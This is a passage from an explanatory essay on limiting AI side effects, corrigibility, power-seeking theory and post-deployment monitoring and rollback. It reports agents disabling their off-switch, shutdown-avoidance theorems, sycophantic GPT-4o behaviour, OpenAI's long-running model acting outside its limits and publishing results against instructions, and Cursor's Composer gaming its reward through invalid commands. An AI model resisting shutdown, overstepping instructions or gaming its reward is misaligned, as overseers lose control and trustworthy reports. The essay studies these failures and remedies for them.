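| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
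| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be destroyed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The Correction test shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more afterwards than one that has shut down, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage disabling the switch.

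AUP passed that test only when the agent had a perfect model of the environment and looked several steps ahead. A model-free version, which compared the effects of a single step, disabled the switch. In a simplified case with $\gamma = 0.996$, a one-step comparison penalises disabling the switch by 1, while the full difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. This weakness is serious for harms that appear late, because the method can penalise them only if the agent predicts them.

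In the Options test, as few as five random objectives were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that many objectives depend on the same things, as Turner and colleagues had hoped. For instance, a spill on a factory floor interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* later evaluated AUP on the delayed game. The agents acted for ten steps without knowing the true objective and were then scored on the best they could still achieve. Over 1,000 random true objectives, the AUP agent beat the ordinary agent 78% of the time in the Options environment but only 49% of the time in Damage. The researchers were unsure why the results differed between the two environments.

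When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP won by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When the true objective was the exact opposite, AUP lost by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. An agent can still push a crate it has left alone if someone turns out to want that, but it can't get the crate out once it has wedged it into a corner.

### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

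Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Besides its reward for the current task, the agent gets a bonus proportional to

$$\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$ and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that task would take from state $s$. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the bonus for every later task that needs the vase. The researchers gave every possible goal state the same probability.

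The future-tasks bonus falls with each additional thing the agent destroys. A simpler rule would reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so it would lose that reward whatever else it did, and the rule would give it no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

The bonus creates its own problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. An agent rewarded for keeping later tasks possible has a reason to take the dish away, since some of those tasks might involve the dish.

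Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, if a task would take $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the agent gets only the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent earns no bonus for saving it. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

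| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method worked perfectly on the smaller puzzle, but it ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box and a third coin. The neural network handled the larger puzzle, averaging 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AUP also works in more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life. All of these environments are still far simpler than a real task such as advising people about their careers.

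The two methods define "doing nothing" differently. At each step, AUP uses what would happen if the agent stopped acting now. Krakovna and colleagues use what would have happened if it had never acted, and give an example where the difference matters. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. AUP penalizes the agent when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the expected result of doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

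Comparing with never having acted fixes this, but that comparison also led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, so neither baseline seems right for every case. The future-tasks method may also lead the agent to put the vase back, since in deterministic environments it gives the same incentives as an earlier method that failed the Offset test.

Both methods resemble the solution to the delayed game. That solution can be written as an average reward minus a penalty for lost ability, with the penalty weighted by $p/(1-p)$. At $p = 1/6$ the weight is 0.2, and it grows as the true objective becomes more likely to be revealed soon. In practice, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest bonus that still let the agent finish its task. Nobody has derived AUP as an exact solution to the game, so the theory supports its general approach more than its details.

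### Someone still has to choose the possible objectives

In the delayed game, the designer has to write a good distribution over objectives instead of one correct objective. This may be easier, but errors in the distribution can still lead to irreversible mistakes.

Suppose the developer of the assistant in the housing example is 90% sure that the user will want to settle in the new city. Committing her to settling there now seems to be worth 0.9 per month, or 9 in total. Waiting can never be worth more than 9, so the assistant commits immediately. But if the chances are actually even, the commitment is worth only 5, which is less than the value of the halfway flat.

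Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that we shouldn't expect it to perform well unless the robot assigns some probability to an objective close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour, probably none of the simple objectives it considered would match what the engineer wants.

Random objectives avoid the need to predict what people will want, but they treat everything as equally worth preserving. This works in a grid with one crate, but in a city nearly every action changes what someone could do later, and most of those changes don't matter to anyone. A penalty that counts them all could make an assistant useless, and if the penalty is weakened enough for the assistant to work, it might not prevent the changes that do matter.

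*The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. If some values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no single true objective. The user may learn that the new city is better for her career and worse for her friendships without learning how to trade one against the other. Keeping both possibilities open would still help her, but the calculation of how long to wait assumes that the true objective will eventually become known.

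### When the agent can influence the answer

In the delayed game, the agent's actions don't affect when the human speaks. But the user in the new job is more likely to speak up when something has gone wrong, and an assistant that keeps reassuring her could delay her speaking up. If the assistant has damaged her trust, she may stop talking to it altogether.

An agent that is trying to maximise the true objective $R$ has no reason to delay learning it, because knowing $R$ can only help. But if an agent maximises its current stand-in for $R$, a correction would stop it from doing so. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* warns that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it.

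The game also assumes that the agent can't change the answer, as the recommender system could when it showed Bob conspiracy theories. Keeping options open doesn't prevent this, because making a person easier to please can increase the agent's ability to do what she wants.

### When keeping options open means gaining power

Money, influence and continued operation are useful for many objectives. An agent that tries to be ready for any of these objectives therefore has a reason to acquire money and influence and to avoid being switched off.

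*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about the different ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. In environments with certain symmetries, most of these reassignments make it optimal to keep more options open. Shutdown closes nearly all of them, so most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid it.

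*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the result doesn't establish that learned or deployed systems will inevitably seek power. The result describes optimal policies, and training may produce something quite different. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that nearly every real choice closes some possibilities and opens others, so one action will rarely keep strictly more options open than another. But the delayed game explicitly requires the agent to value its options, so the concern about power-seeking is more pressing here than for an arbitrary objective.

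AUP partly addresses this by penalising gains in ability. Another approach preserves people's options instead of the agent's, but this can also give the agent more power than intended. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that opens boxes of switches and gives a person the ones she can understand. If each box has ten switches and she understands three, the robot gives her three and keeps seven, so every box increases her power but increases the robot's more.

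*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant helping one user can disempower a bystander. In its illustration, the bystander's choices lead to different futures without the assistant but to the same future with it. A developer who preserves options therefore has to decide whose options to preserve.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes putting correction above everything else. The agent has five separate scores, in this order of priority:

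1. waiting for a human's approval
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact, measured by a version of AUP
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for bypassing the human. In a one-round game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval and leaves the off-switch working. A further result bounds the probability of a violation by agents that act over many steps and have learned these scores imperfectly. The side-effect penalty can then discourage damage without giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

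Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction and still do harm. To show that this design benefits people, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever acting has a lower expected value than stopping, given what the human knows. This assumption is demanding for harms that appear late, because the human has to predict them as accurately as someone giving foresight feedback would.

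### Capable agents with a fixed objective

The case for leaving an objective open depends partly on how dangerous it is to fix one. Marklund and colleagues, whose coding agent loosened a power grid's safety thresholds, prove their results by comparing two agents. The first has no information about the world or its designer's wishes and is mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second can do great damage because it understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward. They call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the average values of these two agents.

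Let $r^*$ be what the designer values and $\hat{r}$ the fixed objective that the agent maximises. If the agent's performance is to stay above the threshold, then under the theorem's assumptions

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits the objective contains about the designer's values. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximises the best reward chosen without any information. $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two biased coins are, here with chances of heads $V^\dagger$ and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$.

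Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's chance of heads is 0.001, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion. The last factor is then about 4 bits, so a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about someone's values, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions of terabytes by supposing that identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. This would mean that safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare, which the theorem doesn't show.

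A further theorem, called Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. However few bits the designer can provide, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation together do better than acting without information. The theorem requires only that the best policies available without information sometimes differ in how well they perform.

The earlier example of 1,000 replies, ten of which exploit a surrogate, shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent picks each reply with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

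| Strength of optimisation $\lambda$ | Average true value of the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −3.8 |

Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a good limit exists but not how to find it. A limited agent also produces less value than a fully capable one might.

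These results apply to an agent that fully optimises a fixed objective about outcomes. Current systems usually stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly optimise anything afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They suggest continually updating the objective, but they haven't proved that this would avoid catastrophe.

The delayed game includes one such update, so its agent doesn't have a single fixed objective. Until the answer arrives, though, the agent maximises $R'$, which the developer fixed by choosing $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is badly wrong, a capable agent could do irreversible damage while it waits. Goldilocks' law suggests limiting how strongly the agent optimises until it knows what people want.

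## Finding harm after deployment and revising the objective

Some flaws in an agent's objective will appear only after deployment, however cautiously the agent acts while it learns what people want. In the earlier example of an assistant that maximised users' income, the developer learned from a survey two years later that many users were lonely. Developers need a routine for noticing such harm, limiting it and changing the objective.

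### From a limited release to a new test

For the career assistant, the routine might go like this.

1. The developer gives the new version to a small random group of users and keeps the others on the old one.
2. Staff and software monitor complaints, conversations and simple counts, such as how often the assistant recommends resigning.
3. The developer contacts users weeks and months later, including those who have stopped using the assistant. Where possible, it also asks other people the advice affected, such as a partner who had to move too.
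4. If the new version's users are doing worse, the developer looks for the reason. It could be chance, a fault in the model, a misleading measurement or something the objective left out.
5. The developer restores the old version, or stops the new one from giving the kind of advice that did harm.
6. The developer changes the objective.
7. The revised version faces the cases that went wrong and some fresh ones, and then goes out in another limited release.

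If the harm looks serious, the developer should roll back first and diagnose afterwards, since restoring the old version doesn't require knowing why the new one failed. Changing the objective is the easiest step to skip, because the rollback has already stopped the harm. But if the developer trains the next version on the same objective, the harm will probably return. The objective may need changing even when no single reply caused the harm.

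### How many cases it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose the developer has followed $n$ independent cases and found no harm. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 harmless cases, the developer can rule out rates of harm above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. With 3,000 cases, a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 would go unseen 74% of the time. Rates this low matter for a popular product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and 1 in 10,000 of them is 50,000 people.

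The rule assumes that the developer learns of every harm. If only one harmed user in ten reports it, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 cases. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the harm depends mostly on who the user is, 30,000 conversations with 300 people are closer to 300 independent cases than to 30,000.

Another assumption is that people can tell when the system caused a harm. This is reasonable when an assistant sends a resignation letter nobody asked for. But suppose 2% of people who change jobs lose the new job within a year anyway, and bad advice raises this to 2.01%. The advice again harms 1 person in 10,000, but nobody can tell which job losses it caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need a trial with about 31 million people in each group. Some slow harms are therefore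 too rare for any realistic trial to find, though they may still affect many people.

Delay adds to the number of people exposed. Suppose the developer admits $r$ new users a day, waits for results from the first $n$, and needs $D$ days after that to diagnose a problem and roll back. If harm takes $L$ days to surface, the number exposed by then is

$$E = n + r(L + D)$$

With 1,000 new users a day, a sample of 30,000, a 60-day lag and 10 days to react, 100,000 people will have used the faulty version by the time the developer responds. If the developer instead stops admitting new users after the first 30,000 and waits, the results arrive on the same day and 70,000 fewer people face the risk.

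It is a serious mistake to treat a first month with few or no reports of harm as success when most of the outcomes are still censored. If the developer then opens the assistant to a million new users a day, 70 million more people will have used it by the time of the rollback. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 7,000 of them will be harmed.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

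Results from the standard tests before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

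A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. We should expect a model trained to earn thumbs-ups to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves users better. More participants would have reduced the random error in the results but not this bias.

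The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could react within five days because users and staff could see the fault in the replies themselves. If someone had left a job or a partner after a flattering reply, the effects would have taken longer to appear. OpenAI's account describes no follow-up of such people, so it is evidence of how quickly a developer can notice bad behaviour, but not much evidence of how quickly it can notice the resulting harm.

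OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an optional early testing phase for interested users. It acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

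Most of these promises concern the tests. OpenAI did not say in its longer account what happened to the reward based on thumbs-up ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much it also revised the objective.

### Pausing a model that works for days

OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public before anyone found the fault. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems the company found in another model while only its own staff had access. This was a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

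One difficulty was that each action in a sequence could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user. It also turned observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the model had done. The model was worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to retain them and reports that this kept it aligned for longer.

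Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

Limiting the release worked here because it kept the problem among people who could report and stop it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI published no counts, and the replays came from the same failures that had guided the repair. Even if 50 replays had produced no serious misses, the upper bound on the rate of serious misses would be about 6%, and only for similar situations. The weeks of renewed use are a better test because they could reveal new problems.

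### Recording what an objective assumed

When a problem appears, the developer needs to know what the objective was supposed to achieve and which assumptions have failed. Staff may have left by then, and hindsight makes it easy to misremember what anyone expected. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers record the objective's purpose and their assumptions before deployment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a document that designers keep updating while the system is in use. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

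For the career assistant, some of the entries might read as follows.

| Entry | What the designer records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the system should achieve, and over what horizon | Better jobs, judged over one year |
| Performance metrics | What the reward includes | Income after a year, satisfaction at six weeks |
| Oversight metrics | What the designer watches but leaves out of the reward | Savings, loneliness, regret |
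| Known failure modes | Earlier reward hacking in similar systems | Flattering users about their prospects |
| Reporting cadence | When to review the report | Every six months |
| Update triggers | Events that require an earlier review | A recession, or a 5-point rise in regret |
| Changelog | What changed, when and why | Income reward reduced after the loneliness survey |

Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to explain why an oversight metric isn't part of the reward. One good reason is that training doesn't directly optimize a metric left out of the reward, so designers can still use it to detect problems. The GPT-4o update shows that problems can be harder to detect when a developer uses the same kind of rating for training and oversight. If the developer later adds loneliness to the reward, it should look for another metric to monitor.

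The reports also have to cover what Gilbert and colleagues call exogenous feedback, in which the world outside the objective changes in response to the system. For example, if thousands of users follow the same advice and apply to the same firms, the advice gets worse for all of them. Designers can't put every such effect into a reward or a planning horizon, but they can state which ones they have left out so that someone knows to look for them.

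An example report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using feedback. Meta had announced that it would retrain the model, but its published material gave no schedule and did not explain how it would weigh users' data against the paid labels used earlier. Users' only direct recourse was to downvote a message. Paid raters agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but often for different reasons. For one version of the model, the raters were much more likely than users to call a bad reply off-topic, while users more often called it rude.

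*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same approach for systems that developers don't describe as reinforcement learning, provided the systems take in data from their surroundings and act towards some goal. This seems right, since a chatbot can change how people behave even if it learns nothing between releases. But a Reward Report only helps if someone with the authority to act on it reads it. Gilbert and colleagues give worked examples but don't test whether the reports lead to earlier or better revisions.

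### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this loop a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products covered by EU safety law (Annex I) and AI for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

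The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 seem to start earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*", an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, dates both duties from 2 August 2026 for products in Section A of Annex I. The European Commission had proposed delaying only parts of the Act that don't include these articles. The timing is awkward because the delay does cover the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a provider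 would have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet bind it. The date is the tracker's reading of the law, so providers should check it against the amended text.

Even when fully in force, these duties would miss much of the harm discussed here. A general assistant that gives career advice is probably not a high-risk system. Loneliness two years after a move is unlikely to count as a serious incident, and the 15-day reporting limit starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. The law can require a provider to look for harm and report what it finds, but it doesn't make slow harm easier to attribute.

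### Retraining every few hours

Some developers shorten the time between deploying a model and updating it by training directly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this for Composer, the AI agent in its code editor. Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. Training on real users' responses avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce. The data also comes from the current model or a very recent one, which largely avoids the problem of learning from an old model's actions.

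In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no sample sizes. Whether users keep an edit is a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up, because they may have run the code before deciding.

The team also describes two faults in the reward. At first, the team discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The team fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise the model for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and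 changed the reward again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulated benchmark. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because users don't object to every fault. A programmer soon objects to an agent that won't write code, but people rated sycophantic replies more highly than honest ones. Fast retraining on users' reactions could therefore fix an agent's refusal to write code within days, but make sycophancy worse just as quickly.

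Frequent releases also make late outcomes harder to use. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. If a harm took 60 days to appear, a developer releasing a version every five hours would have released 288 more versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in future, with less frequent feedback on more complete results, and are adapting the method to this.

### When learning from use helps and when it decays

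Cursor's account covers one product that its developers can watch closely. Kongsilp tested what happens over weeks and months when a model keeps training on its own work with nobody checking the result. In the experiments mentioned earlier, a judge mistook polite thanks for success. In other runs in the same simulated shop, the model judged its own attempts. It started with a score of about 13 out of 100.

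| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model, from its own steps | 55 | 27 |
| The model, from its own steps and the user's words | 45 | 23 |

A developer who stopped checking after a week would have considered all three a success. In separate year-long runs, the self-judging model that also read the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes was still at 61. Three changes meant to protect what the model had already learned did not stop the decline.

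The best evidence about the cause comes from the first night of training, when every run was at about the same level. Of 20 runs in which a separate judge read the users' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Among the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never accepted any training examples. Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failures in their training examples also tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures to learn from.

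A few correct examples were enough for large gains, probably because the lesson was simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase on 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it did so on 99%, but the quality of what it bought hardly changed. Results may differ for skills that take longer to learn. The comparison is also imperfect because only the runs without access to the true outcome got a second try at failed tasks.

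Learning from accurate lessons does not guarantee lasting improvement. In the runs with a stricter judge, the gains slowly faded. The larger customer-service model fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised, even though it learned only from true successes, mostly on airline tasks.

Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, adding verified outcomes where they exist, and balancing the training examples across skills. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems, but the rule of learning only from verdicts that users could check doesn't depend on the model's size.

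### Harm that the loop misses or cannot undo

Rolling back to the old model doesn't return the savings of someone who has already moved. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, the model published results on a public site despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the results in their own work. The results were harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled private data either.

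Limited release reduces irreversible harm by exposing fewer people to it, which is enough when each harm is small. Reviewing thirty thousand cases is a reasonable way to look for bad job advice, but not for an action that could black out a country, because even one failure would be unacceptable. For actions like that, developers have to rely on tests in isolated settings and on preserving future options.

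Adding more users won't solve the problem of unreported harm. Rodemann and colleagues point out that people who don't respond often differ systematically from those who do, and that a larger sample doesn't remove the resulting bias. Suppose the assistant harms 5% of users. If 20% of the harmed users answer the follow-up survey and 50% of the others do, the survey will show a harm rate of about 2%. With ten times as many users, the estimate would be more precise but still about 2%.

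The developer can correct this by choosing some of the non-responders at random and trying hard to reach them. In the example, about 8% of non-responders came to harm, and weighting the two groups' rates by group size gives the true 5%. But this fails if people can't be reached or don't connect the harm with the advice. It also leaves out people who never used the assistant.

Another weakness of revision is that developers can only fix the faults they notice. How much a fix achieves depends on how many separate faults cause the harm. If one fault harms 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people will probably reveal it, and a single patch removes it. If instead 100 unrelated faults each harm 1 user in a million, the total rate is the same and the trial will again turn up about three harms. But the developer could then successfully fix every fault the trial revealed and still remove only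 about 3% of the risk.

Patches can also shift the problem elsewhere, as when Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions, and training against a monitor doesn't remove failures the monitor can't detect. The revised system therefore needs to be tested on new cases and, ideally, with a measure that wasn't used in the repair.

The incidents seen so far can be used to make a rough estimate of how much is still hidden. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has occurred only once. If a release produces 50 incidents and 40 are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 80%, and patching all 50 would probably leave most of the harm in place.
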